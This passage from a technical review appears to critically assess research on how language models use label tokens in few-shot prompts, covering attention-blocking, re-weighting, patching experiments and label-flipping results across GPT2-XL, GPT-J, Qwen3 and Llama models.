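The averages are 0.14 for *S*<sub>wp</sub>, 0.05 for *S*<sub>pq</sub> and 0.02 for *S*<sub>ww</sub>. GPT2-XL's shallow layers had a similar profile, with *S*<sub>wp</sub> high and *S*<sub>pq</sub> low. In deeper layers, *S*<sub>wp</sub> fell and *S*<sub>pq</sub> became the largest of the three. *S*<sub>wp</sub> and *S*<sub>pq</sub> were both usually above *S*<sub>ww</sub>. The hypothesis was based on this pattern, so the pattern can't also be an independent test of it.

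Part of the pattern would appear in any decoder-only transformer. In the last layer, only attention at the final position can affect the prediction, because no later layer can pass information to it from other positions. The gradient for every other connection is zero, so *S*<sub>wp</sub> is zero in that layer whatever the model has learned. *S*<sub>ww</sub> shrinks too, since its average includes nearly all of those zeros. If the final position of a 100-token prompt with two label tokens drew equally on every earlier token in the last layer, *S*<sub>pq</sub> would still be about 50 times *S*<sub>ww</sub>, even though the label tokens would matter no more than any others.

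A fairer comparison is between connections into the final position from label tokens and those from other tokens. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, examined these connections in LLaMA-7B using a close variant of the same score. In layer 14, near the middle of the model, connections from the demonstrations' answer tokens scored highest. The researchers then copied those tokens' states into a prompt with random answers. On a task of labelling strings as long or short, this gave 63% accuracy, compared with 72% for a normal prompt and 50% for guessing. So averaging doesn't fully explain the saliency pattern, at least in that model.

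### Cutting the label tokens off

To test the first half of the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues zeroed the attention from label tokens to all earlier tokens in every head of the first five layers, so that each label token could attend only to itself in those layers. For comparison, they did the same in the last five layers.

They measured the effect of the cut in two ways. Label loyalty is the share of inputs on which the model gives the same label with and without the cut. Word loyalty compares the model's five most probable next words, from the whole vocabulary, with and without the cut. It uses Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two lists. Two lists with three words in common contain seven distinct words, so they score 3/7, or 43%.

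| Model | Layers cut | Label loyalty | Word loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | First five | 44.03% | 6.30% |
| GPT2-XL | Last five | 99.61% | 99.52% |
| GPT-J | First five | 62.13% | 53.77% |
| GPT-J | Last five | 99.01% | 97.76% |

Cutting off the label tokens in the first five layers badly disrupted GPT2-XL's output. Across the four tasks, its answers with and without the cut agreed only 44% of the time, compared with about 29% expected if the answers had been unrelated and evenly spread over the labels. The lists of words it predicted with and without the cut had less than one word in common on average. As a control, Wang and colleagues cut off randomly chosen non-label tokens instead. This disturbed the output far less, so the size of the cut alone doesn't explain the damage.

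The control doesn't show what information the label tokens lost, however. The cut separated each one from its own review, the earlier demonstrations and the template, including the word "Sentiment:" just before it. Without the template, a label token's representation may no longer encode that it is an answer. One AG News example suggests this. Without the cut, GPT2-XL's three most probable words were "World", "Technology" and "Politics". With the cut, the top five were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". "World" still ranked above the other three labels, but topic names were no longer among the most probable words. The hypothesis requires the label tokens to gather the meaning of the demonstrations, but the loyalty scores could be the same if the cut only disrupted information about the format.

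The contrast with the last five layers is also weaker evidence than it appears. A cut in the last layer can't change the prediction in any transformer, because no later layer uses the label tokens' states. A cut four layers earlier can affect the prediction only through the few layers that remain, and by then each label token has already gathered information in the first 43 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers. One would therefore expect near-perfect loyalty even if label tokens kept gathering information well into the middle of the network.

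Gao and Gao later found that heads in the middle layers write a sentence's class into the label tokens, and heads in the upper layers read it. If the same holds for GPT2-XL, the first five layers probably supply something that the middle layers need, rather than gathering all the information themselves. Wang and colleagues varied the number of layers they cut, and found that the damage grew as they extended the cut upwards from the first layer. Cutting a fixed band of five layers at different depths would have shown more precisely where the gathering happens.

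### Deep-layer attention and the answer

Wang and colleagues tested the second half of the hypothesis by measuring whether attention to the label tokens predicts the model's answer. For each layer, they summed the attention from the final position to each label token across all heads. They then used AUC-ROC to measure how well these sums predicted the model's own answers.

For SST-2, the AUC-ROC is the probability that the "Positive" label token received more attention for a randomly chosen review that the model called "Positive" than for a randomly chosen one that it called "Negative". A value of 0.5 means that attention carries no information about the answer, and 1 means that it separates the answers perfectly. The score reached about 0.8 in the deep layers of both models.

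To show where along the network this relation builds up, they added the excess over 0.5 from layer to layer:

$$R_l = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{l} (\text{AUC}_i - 0.5)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\text{AUC}_i - 0.5)}$$

*N* is the number of layers. *R* stayed near zero through the first few layers and rose mainly in the middle and later ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model forms its prediction mostly in the deep layers. But *R* adds up correlations, so if ten layers in a row attend to "Positive" because of one earlier computation, each adds to *R* as though it had contributed separately.

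The correlation also does not show whether the attention causes the answer. By the deep layers, the final position may already favour one label and attend to the matching token as a result. Settling this requires changing the attention and observing the answer.

Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, did something close to that. They trained only the matrices that produce queries and keys, on 512 prompts with known answers. They computed the loss from attention rather than from the model's output. In heads whose attention at the final position went largely to label tokens, the loss penalised attention to the wrong labels and rewarded attention to the right ones. Average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 50.13% to 67.74% for GPT2-XL, from 66.60% to 80.20% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and from 75.29% to 79.64% for Qwen2.5-32B.

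So attention to label tokens can steer the answer, even in models well beyond those that Wang and colleagues tested. This supports the second half of the hypothesis, but the evidence is incomplete. The training taught the heads to pick the correct label, and a model without that training might still reach its answers another way.

In the experiments where all eight demonstrations had the same label and the query belonged to the other class, Liu used the logit lens, which decodes the residual stream at each layer as if it were the last. In Llama-3.2-1B, the correct label was ahead on nearly every query in layers 9 to 11, but on none by layer 14. Liu argues that anchoring doesn't explain this pattern, because it predicts a push towards the demonstrated label but not a correct answer that forms first and is then replaced. The late reversal does fit the idea that the model reads the answer from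 label tokens in the deep layers. It is less certain that the correct answer forms in the middle layers, because every scored query had the same correct label, and a decoder that favoured that word for any input would have scored just as well.

### Re-weighting the anchors

Wang and colleagues also built three applications on the hypothesis and counted their success as further support. One raises accuracy by adjusting how strongly the model attends to each label token. Its derivation treats every attention head as a small classifier.

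Let *a* with subscript *i* be the attention that one head at the final position gives to the label token of class *i*, out of *C* classes. Wang and colleagues treat these weights as the head's votes, and approximate the whole model as a weighted sum of the votes of all heads. The softmax formula gives each weight as an exponential divided by a sum over all tokens. That sum is the same for every label, so it cancels when one weight is divided by another:

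$$\log \frac{a_i}{a_C} = \frac{q \cdot (k_i - k_C)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The vector *q* is the head's query vector at the final position, and the *k* vectors are the keys at the label tokens. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, has nearly the same form:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(Y=i)}{\Pr(Y=C)} = \beta_0^i + \beta^i \cdot x$$

The scaled query vector corresponds to the features *x*, and the difference between two keys corresponds to the coefficients. The demonstrations determine the keys and therefore set the coefficients. The attention formula has no intercept, the constant that makes a class more or less likely whatever the input, and anchor re-weighting adds one. Adding a constant *b* to the log-ratio multiplies the attention weight by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>, so an intercept of 1.1 triples the weight on that label token.

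In practice, the method multiplies the attention weights on the label tokens after the softmax and doesn't rescale the weights to sum to one, so attention to all other tokens is unchanged. Every head in every layer has its own intercept for each label. GPT2-XL has 1,200 heads and SST-2 has two labels, so the method learns 2,400 parameters. Gradient descent fits them on eight extra labelled reviews, four per class.

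The analogy is inexact in two ways. First, a head's vote counts as one for "Positive" only if what the head copies raises the probability of "Positive". That depends on the head's value vectors, which the derivation omits. Second, a sum of many such classifiers is not itself a logistic regression. The method still works despite both problems because training fits the intercepts to the model's actual output.

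| Accuracy of GPT2-XL | SST-2 | TREC | AG News | EmoC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.3% | 57.6% | 73.3% | 15.4% | 51.9% |
| Five per class (three for AG News) | 64.8% | 60.4% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 46.9% |
| One per class, re-weighted | 90.1% | 60.9% | 81.9% | 41.6% | 68.6% |

Average accuracy rose from 51.90% to 68.64%, and accuracy on SST-2 rose from 61.28% to 90.07%. The second row controls for the extra data. GPT2-XL did worse on average when the extra examples were put in the prompt, so the gain depends on using them for training. But SST-2 and EmoC account for 82% of the improvement, and TREC gained only three points.

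#### A label bias would explain much of the gain

An intercept corrects a bias towards one label. If GPT2-XL already extracted the right information but favoured "Positive" on every review, re-weighting could raise its accuracy by removing that bias, and the improvement would be little evidence about anchors. In principle, re-weighting can also raise both labels' weights in a head that distinguishes them well, which gives that head more influence on the answer. We can judge how much of the gain comes from each effect by comparing re-weighting with a method that doesn't change attention.

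In *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2022) collected GPT2-XL's output probabilities on unlabelled inputs, fitted one bell-shaped cluster per class, and drew a new decision boundary between the clusters. With four SST-2 demonstrations, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.4%, matching the re-weighted model, and the standard deviation across random seeds fell from 13.7 points to 0.6. Evidently, GPT2-XL could already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, but its original decision boundary was badly placed.

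The attention training of Cho and colleagues invites the same question. They also used GPT2-XL with four demonstrations, and they share five datasets with Han and colleagues. The table compares the results on four of them:

| GPT2-XL | Attention training (Cho and colleagues) | New decision boundary (Han and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67.9% → 87.9% | 66.3% → 90.4% |
| SST-5 | 30.7% → 37.6% | 31.3% → 39.6% |
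| Subj | 51.0% → 75.1% | 53.4% → 74.8% |
| TREC | 35.3% → 51.8% | 23.8% → 46.0% |

The templates and samples differ, so small gaps between the results are not meaningful. Still, moving the boundary without any labels did about as well as retraining the attention on 512 labelled prompts. Both methods may fix the same fault in this model.

*SNU_IDS at SemEval-2019 Task 3* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2019) reports that only 15% of the EmoC test examples have one of the three emotion labels, and the other 85% are "Others". If the test sample that Wang and colleagues drew has the same mix, GPT2-XL got at most 18% of the "Others" examples right, since its overall accuracy was 15.44%. After re-weighting, it got at least 31% of them right, because getting every emotional example right would add only 15 points to its accuracy. So at least 11 of the 26 points gained on EmoC came from the "Others" examples.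 A classifier that always answered "Others" would score about 85%, twice the re-weighted model's accuracy.

The accuracy gain is consistent with anchoring, but it doesn't show where the output bias arises. Uneven attention to the label tokens could cause the bias, and re-weighting would then correct it at the source. The bias could also arise elsewhere, with the intercepts merely offsetting it.

### Compressing the demonstrations

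If the label tokens hold what the model needs from the demonstrations, the rest of the demonstration text should be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues tested this by computing the demonstrations' internal states once, keeping only some of them, and placing those in front of each new query at every layer.

In preliminary experiments, the model could no longer do the task when Wang and colleagues kept only the label tokens' states. They suggested that it also needs the formatting to determine what kind of output to give, so they kept the states of the template words as well. They compared this with feeding in the label and template words as plain text, without the reviews, and with keeping the states of an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

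| Kept from the demonstrations | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT-J accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.90% | 56.82% |
| States of label and template tokens | 45.04% | 55.59% |
| Label and template words as text | 38.77% | 40.83% |
| States of random tokens | 31.80% | 39.72% |

GPT-J's accuracy fell by just over one point. This slightly understates the change, because the model gave a different label on 11% of inputs and most of the resulting losses and gains cancelled out. GPT2-XL's accuracy fell by seven points, and it gave a different label on about a fifth of inputs. The method made inference 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast, with the largest speed-up on TREC, where the demonstrations are long compared with the query.

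The comparison with plain text is the most informative because both versions contain the same words, but only the stored states come from a run in which those words followed reviews. For GPT-J the difference is almost 15 points, so the states of these tokens carry information gathered from the demonstrations. This supports the first half of the hypothesis more directly than the blocking test does.

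This result supports the hypothesis for label and template tokens together, though. The second "Review:" in a prompt comes after a complete demonstration and can gather information just as a label token can, and so can "Sentiment:", which follows the review. Wang and colleagues did not report a test that kept the template tokens' states and dropped the label tokens' states, so we can't tell how much of the 15 points comes from each. Label states failed on their own, which suggests that the template tokens contribute some of it.

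### Which classes the model confuses

The classifier equation also predicts that the model will confuse two classes if their label tokens have nearly the same key. The difference between the keys is then close to zero, so a head will give the two tokens similar attention whatever the query.

Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT2-XL on TREC, using one demonstration for each of the six classes. Differences between keys affect attention only in directions that the queries use, so they found the ten directions along which the query vectors varied most, projected the keys onto these, and weighted each direction by the amount of variation. They combined all heads and divided each distance between two classes by the largest one; a small value predicts heavy confusion. For each pair of classes, they measured actual confusion by how well the model's probabilities separated the questions in one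 class from those in the other, again using AUC-ROC.

Predictions from the keys were correct for the most confused pair, "Description" and "Entity", and reasonably good for the next most confused pairs, "Entity" with "Abbreviation" and "Description" with "Abbreviation". Six classes form only 15 pairs, and Wang and colleagues judged the match from two heat maps, without giving a correlation coefficient.

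The result fits the second half of the hypothesis because it links errors to the keys that deep-layer heads would use. It is weaker evidence for the first half, because a key reflects the label word itself as well as any information the token has gathered. "Description" and "Entity" are both vague, abstract nouns, so their keys might be close together even if the label tokens had gathered nothing from the demonstrations. Replacing the label words with arbitrary ones while keeping the same questions would separate the two explanations.

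### Why the link to order needs separate evidence

Wang and colleagues never varied order on its own in their main experiments. Each random seed changed both the demonstrations and their order, and the published figures average over five seeds. They treated order mainly as a measurement problem. When measuring confusion, they preferred AUC-ROC to the model's chosen labels partly because the order of the examples distorts the model's output probabilities. They also tested only four classification tasks and, apart from a check on LLaMA-33B in an appendix, no model above 6 billion parameters.

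Some of their measures can't detect an order effect even if the anchors produce one. Suppose the last label token in a prompt always gets twice the attention it would get if it came first. The doubling applies equally to every query in that prompt, so it doesn't change how the queries rank by attention to that token, and AUC-ROC for two labels depends only on this ranking. The score of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either a strong recency bias in attention or none.

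Re-weighting has the opposite problem, because it could correct an order effect without revealing it. With one demonstration per class, the intercept for "Negative" is also the intercept for whatever position the negative demonstration occupies. If GPT2-XL favours "Negative", the cause may be the word itself or that its demonstration came last. Training the intercepts on one order and applying them to the reverse order would distinguish the two causes. A correction for the word should still help, while a correction for the position would increase the bias.

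Two later results bear on demonstration order, but neither isolates its effect. Zheng and colleagues found that saliency increased from the first demonstration to the last when LLaMA-7B named capital cities, but not when it classified strings by length. Any tendency to draw more on later answers would then depend on the task. Cho and colleagues measured how often a model gives a query the same answer when the demonstrations change. Their attention training raised this rate from 68% to 83% for GPT2-XL and from 77% to 92% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The demonstrations themselves were different each time, so the measure combines the effects of order and content.

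The blocking test comes closest to an experiment that could locate the source of the order effect. It cuts label tokens off from all earlier text, which stops one demonstration from altering the next one's label token but also stops each label token from attending to its own review. A narrower test would block attention only between demonstrations and leave attention within each one intact. The block would have to cover every token in a demonstration, because other tokens could still relay earlier content to the label token. If the answers under PPNN and NNPP then moved closer together while accuracy held up, part of the order effect must have come from attention between demonstrations. If the gap stayed the same, the effect would more likely come from how the final position uses the demonstrations.

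## What a label token stores and how later layers read it

Both possibilities depend on what a label token holds and how later layers use it. Gao and Gao traced this in three base models without instruction tuning (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). In their account, each label token works as a memory cell whose value is the label and whose key is the class of the sentence before the token. Attention heads at the final position attend to the cells whose keys match the query's class and copy their values.

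This division is possible because a head computes keys and values with different matrices. The key matrix can pick out the sentence's class while the value matrix picks out the label.

If the running prompt used "foo" for "Positive" and "bar" for "Negative", the label token after "Subpar acting" would have the value "bar" and a key for negative reviews. For the query "Amazing", the heads would attend to the two label tokens with a positive key and copy "foo". Since "foo" has nothing to do with praise, the model could only get the pairing from the prompt.

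### Prompts that differ in one place

Gao and Gao mostly used arbitrary labels of this kind. Each demonstration was a sentence, an arrow and a label on one line. Some classes were defined by meaning, such as topic or sentiment, and others by surface patterns. In one set of prompts, each "sentence" was three invented words, labeled "quil" if the words ended in "-om" and "zorp" if they ended in "-ak".

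To trace each effect, they copied chosen keys, values or head outputs between prompts that matched token for token outside one span, and measured how much the margin changed. They compared each group of heads with random heads from the same layers, and retested the groups on new prompts.

The account covers prompts with two classes, short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of component in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

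### Labels act through values, sentence classes through keys

The first experiment swaps "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt without changing the sentences. This makes the other label correct, and the margin for the original answer falls by 7.18 nats in Qwen, 5.55 in SmolLM3 and 4.92 in Llama. A margin would fall by about 7.18 nats if it went from +3.6 to −3.6.

Copying the label tokens' keys and values from the exchanged prompt at every layer reproduced these drops exactly. Gao and Gao prove that this would happen in any transformer, even one with random weights, so the result is not evidence of anything the model has learned. Their proof also covers any other set of positions where two prompts differ. Reordered prompts differ at nearly every demonstration token, so patching all of those tokens would reproduce the order effect without explaining it.

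Narrower patches are informative because they might not carry the effect. In Qwen, copying only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of it. (Gao and Gao count layers from zero, so Qwen's run from 0 to 35.) Qwen's heads share keys and values in groups of four, which gives 72 groups in those nine layers. Three groups carried about half the effect. In SmolLM3, keys and values from layers 21 to 29 together carried 2.94 of the 5.55 nats.

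The second experiment keeps the labels and replaces one demonstration's sentence with a sentence from the other class, so "foo" follows a complaint instead of a compliment. With six demonstrations, this lowered Qwen's margin by 2.87 nats. The table shows how much of each change passed through the eight heads that attended most selectively to matching labels.

| Change to the prompt (Qwen) | Full effect | Through eight heads' values | Through eight heads' keys |
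|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| One sentence replaced, other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

Exchanging the labels acts through values, while changing a sentence's class acts through keys. In each case, the other route had a small effect in the opposite direction. For the second experiment, Gao and Gao report that keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 nats of the 2.87-nat effect, but their table of effects lists this patch as copying both keys and values. The results for the eight heads separate the two routes cleanly, but those heads account for only about a fifth of the effect.

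Changing the sentence is a stronger test of the anchor hypothesis than exchanging the labels, because the label token is the same word in both prompts, so any difference in its internal state must have come from earlier text. This also means the proof about patching at every layer doesn't apply.

As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. The margin changed by +0.08 nats on average (95% interval −0.07 to +0.23), and no patch from the altered prompt moved it by more than 0.06. They conclude that only the sentence's class affects the answer. The averages support this, but they would also be near zero if the effects raised the margin on some prompts and lowered it on others.

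Changing one sentence had a much smaller effect in the other two models (−0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and −0.23 in Llama). Gao and Gao patched Llama's label tokens in four bands of seven layers. Patching the two middle bands, layers 7 to 13 and 14 to 20, had an effect of −0.15 nats each, compared with −0.02 for the first band and −0.04 for the last. Each patch copied keys and values together, so the results show at what depth the class matters but not whether the keys or the values carry it.

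#### An earlier version of the idea

*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) had already proposed that values hold the label and keys allow a comparison with the query. In one example, Yu and Ananiadou gave GPT2-large a short prompt that labelled "love" and "like" as "bar" and numbers as "foo", then decoded one head's value and key vectors into the closest vocabulary words. At the label after "love", the value decoded to words such as "BAR" and "Barron", and the key decoded to "kisses", "goddess" and "love".

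Yu and Ananiadou's main experiments used Llama-7B and GPT-J, and they attributed the effect of exchanging labels mainly to changes in attention. This can be consistent with the finding that exchanged labels act through values, because the two studies count attention differently. Yu and Ananiadou tracked each label word, while Gao and Gao compared the same positions before and after the exchange. In Yu and Ananiadou's prompts, the last two demonstrations belonged to the same class as the query, so exchanging the labels moved "foo" from the matching demonstrations to the others. A head that kept attending to the same two positions would therefore attend less to "foo" and more to "bar". In Llama-7B, attention to "foo" fell by 22% in the heads that promoted "foo", and attention to "bar" rose by 91% in those that promoted "bar". If heads select positions by class, both studies' results would be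 expected.

### Writing the class into the label token

A label token has to get the class of its sentence through attention. In Qwen, about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from the label token back to the words of its sentence and add a class signal to the label token's residual stream. Gao and Gao call these heads writers. No writer carried more than 5% of the effect of changing a sentence, but the top twenty together carried 64% to 92%. Removing six writers did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers, so the evidence for this group comes from patching, not removal.

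The components that write to a label token add nearly the same direction whether the label is "foo" or "bar", and the sign along that direction indicates the class. One direction is enough to distinguish two classes, so the experiments don't show how much a label token could store in a richer task.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patched state has already passed through every earlier layer of the run it came from. A successful patch at layer 21 therefore shows that the class is present there, but not which layer wrote it. To study how the class is written, Gao and Gao added the class direction to SmolLM3's label tokens, on tasks that the model couldn't learn from the demonstrations alone. They also supplied the class of the query. Adding the full amount at layer 16 raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while splitting it over layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 raised it by 0.56. With twice the amount,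 the gain fell to 0.20 nats for the single addition and rose to 0.69 for the split one. They infer that each layer reshapes what the previous one wrote, and that a signal added all at once would miss part of this reshaping.

The model never learned to follow some rules from demonstrations alone, including whether a number word was odd or even, which letter came third in a word, and rules about digits. A simple linear readout couldn't recover these classes from the residual stream at the final position in any layer. When Gao and Gao wrote the class direction into both the relevant label tokens and the query of an odd-or-even prompt, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Writing it in only one of the two places had almost no effect. Because Gao and Gao supplied the class themselves, the improvement shows that later layers can use a stored class that the model failed to compute, but not that the model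 can learn the rule.

### Reading it back

In Qwen, about ninety upper-layer heads, called reader heads, attend from the final position to label tokens whose class matches the query's and copy their labels. Removing twenty of these heads together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats on new prompts, about as much as the whole margin on twelve-demonstration prompts of that kind (0.68 nats). Removing twenty random heads raised it by 0.02 nats.

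The query must also carry a class signal. Two heads, in layers 22 and 23, write most of the part of this signal that Gao and Gao could trace to named components. Copying these two heads' outputs from a prompt with a query of the other class accounted for 40% of the resulting change in the margin. The signal they write is almost perpendicular to the one in the label tokens, and the heads that read the label tokens use their query and key matrices to convert the two signals into a form that can be matched. In SmolLM3 and Llama, more heads share in writing the query's signal.

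No single reader is essential, since removing any one caused a drop of at most 0.09 nats. No head in Qwen writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. This low output is only part of the reason there are so many readers. With invented words as labels, removing seventeen of twenty readers caused a loss of 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the other three recovered only about half of it, so the seventeen evidently carry information that the three lack.

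Yu and Ananiadou reported a more concentrated mechanism. Disabling six heads, about 1% of the total, cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. That average includes only cases where the disabled heads promote the correct label. Disabling the heads that promote the other label raised accuracy to about 99% in both models. The intervention mostly pushed the model towards one answer, so it doesn't show that the six heads do all the matching.

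Gao and Gao also tested whether the named heads were enough by keeping them at the final position and replacing every other head's output there with its output on a different prompt. With 79 heads kept, the margin fell from 1.14 to 0.67 nats with invented-word labels and from 0.55 to 0.27 with labels such as "foo". Random sets of about the same size left almost no margin. A later set of 189 of the model's 1,152 heads gave a larger margin than the intact model, because some of the replaced heads work against the answer. The rest of the prompt ran normally, so this test covers reading but not writing.

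#### How much attention the matching labels get

Gao and Gao set the score of a non-matching label token to zero, so each one contributes 1 to the sum in the softmax. They assume that every matching label token has the same score *L*, and so contributes *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. If *n* of the *N* demonstrations match the query, and the attention sink and all other tokens together contribute *B*, the matching label tokens receive

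$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + B}$$

Gao and Gao split *B* into the sink and the remaining tokens, but their fits can't tell the two apart.

Suppose a reader has *e*<sup>*L*</sup> = 9 and *B* = 12. If twelve demonstrations are split equally between two classes, six labels match, and together they receive 54/(54 + 6 + 12) = 75% of the attention. If the twelve are split equally among six classes, two labels match, and together they receive 18/(18 + 10 + 12) = 45%. The total falls, but each matching label's share rises from 12.5% to 22.5%.

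The formula is only a rewriting of the softmax. The empirical claim is that a head's two constants stay the same as the prompt changes. Gao and Gao fitted the constants on twelve-demonstration prompts with two, three, four and six classes. The fitted values came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This test is lenient because it fits two constants to four points, and many of the heads put only a few hundredths of their attention on matching labels. In a harder test, the same constants predicted attention on new prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

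The predictions failed with eighteen demonstrations. The median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set, and over 90% of heads gave the matching labels less attention than predicted. One Qwen reader head gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine. With fixed constants, the second figure would have been about 25%. For reasons Gao and Gao don't know, each head seems to give the matching class a roughly fixed total amount of attention, so each matching label gets less as more are added.

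The formula can't describe an effect of order, because *n* and *N* don't depend on how the demonstrations are arranged. It also gives every matching label the same score, although the readers give later ones more weight. Any effect of order on reading must come from differences like this between label tokens that the formula treats as equal.

#### A signal that a label has appeared twice

The readers attend to label tokens much more when a label in the prompt repeats. Accuracy was about 20% with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. In Qwen, sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label token to earlier copies of the same label, and later heads collect this information at the final position. When Gao and Gao added the resulting signal to prompts without repeats, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels in three readers,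 which freed attention for the labels. The sixteen heads supply only about half of the signal, and the source of the rest is unknown. Llama depends less on this signal, as it still produced a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. Rearranging demonstrations doesn't change how often each label appears, so repetition alone can't explain why two orders give different answers.

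### What this changes in the anchor hypothesis

Gao and Gao's results support both halves of the hypothesis but narrow the first, because in their tasks only the sentence's class measurably affected the average answer.

The depth also differs. Wang and colleagues placed the gathering in shallow layers and supported this by cutting off label tokens in the first five of GPT2-XL's 48 layers. In Qwen, the writers run from the eleventh to the twenty-fourth of 36 layers, mostly in the middle of the network, and the last six of those layers are in the half that Wang and colleagues would call deep. Writing and reading also overlap, since the main reader layers start at the twenty-second. "Shallow" is therefore accurate only in the sense that a label token has to receive the class before a later layer can read it. The early layers still matter because they process the label's identity, detect repeats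 and prepare the sentence representations that the writers use.

The difference may come partly from the models and partly from the prompts. Wang and colleagues used one demonstration per class in their main tests, so no label repeated. When arbitrary labels don't repeat, Qwen's readers mostly attend to the sink. GPT2-XL was given labels such as "Positive", whose meaning can suggest an answer without any lookup, so a drop in its performance doesn't necessarily mean that a lookup failed.

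### When the labels have meanings of their own

To separate lookup from word meaning, Gao and Gao wrote the same prompts with natural labels and with swapped labels. In the natural version, sentences about animals had the label "animal" and sentences about food had the label "food". In the swapped version, sentences about animals had the label "food" and vice versa. For each version, they measured the margin in favour of the answer that the demonstrations implied.

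Let *R* be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and *P* the part that follows what the words mean. With natural labels the two work together, and with exchanged labels they oppose each other:

$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P \qquad M_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P$$

*R* is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and *P* is half their difference. In Qwen3-4B the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives about 2.9 for *R* and 2.5 for *P*. Across the three main models, *R* was 2.7 to 2.9 and *P* was 2.2 to 2.7. Treating *R* and *P* as separate causes assumes that exchanging the labels doesn't change the strength of either. If the model follows demonstrations less when they contradict the words, *R* is an average of a stronger and a weaker effect.

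This matters for order because most experiments on order use meaningful labels, and the same disturbance to the memory could seem harmless or severe depending on the label words. Suppose a bad order halved *R* in Qwen3-4B and left *P* unchanged. With natural labels, the average margin would drop from 5.4 to about 4.0 nats, and most answers would probably stay the same. With exchanged labels, it would drop from 0.35 to about −1.1 nats, and the typical answer would flip.

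The lookup depends on the readers in a way that the meaning part does not. Removing the feedforward blocks outside a named late group caused a drop of 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 with labels such as "foo". The lookup also involves more heads when labels are real words. Gao and Gao found that the heads they had identified with arbitrary labels preserved only about a quarter of *R* in Qwen, and they had to add 110 more, including readers that had barely mattered before. Heads seem to copy a word like "animal" into the answer more easily than an arbitrary token.

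The balance between *R* and *P* shifts with size:

| Qwen3 base model | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | *R* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

This may explain a result in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei et al., 2023), which reversed the labels in demonstrations for several model families. Small models mostly kept to the meaning of the words, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% accuracy because it followed the reversed labels. The paper described following reversed labels as an ability that emerges with scale. In the Qwen3 family, readers already exist at 0.6 billion parameters, and both parts of the margin grow with model size, but *R* grows faster.

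Instruction tuning strengthened both parts in Qwen3-4B, to 7.3 nats for *R* and 6.75 for *P*, and left their ratio almost unchanged. Another instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows a similar balance in its answers. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave it eight demonstrations with reversed sentiment labels, and its answers followed the reversed labels on 52.6% of SST-2 reviews and 51.6% of IMDB reviews. Two opposing influences of similar strength would produce such figures, but so would giving every review the same label if the test sets were balanced. Distinguishing these explanations would require the margins for individual reviews.

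## Whether other tokens also carry the task

Gao and Gao's prompts had almost no template, only an arrow between each sentence and its label. Ordinary prompts repeat words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:" in every demonstration. Wang and colleagues found that keeping the label tokens' states was not enough for the task unless they also kept the states of these template words. The template may therefore hold part of what the model takes from the demonstrations.

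How much a label token's contribution matters for the anchor hypothesis depends on which part of the task it supplies. It can supply the set of allowed answers, so that the model answers "Positive" and not "good" or "five stars", or it can supply the mapping from inputs to answers. Only the mapping requires the label token to gather information from the review before it, because "Positive" is an allowed answer whatever the review says.

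### Allowed answers and the mapping

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave each demonstration a random label from the task's own list, which removed the mapping from inputs to labels but kept the allowed answers. They tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

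Min and colleagues then used random English words as labels, so the demonstrations also no longer showed which answers were allowed. Models that predicted the label from the input scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the right list. Models run in reverse, choosing whichever label made the input most probable, lost at most two points. A model used this way doesn't have to produce a label, so a list of allowed answers helps it little.

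Some drops in performance were much larger than the averages. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news, and making every label wrong lowered it by nearly 10 points across five classification datasets. Three of the models also did little better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so their scores could not fall much.

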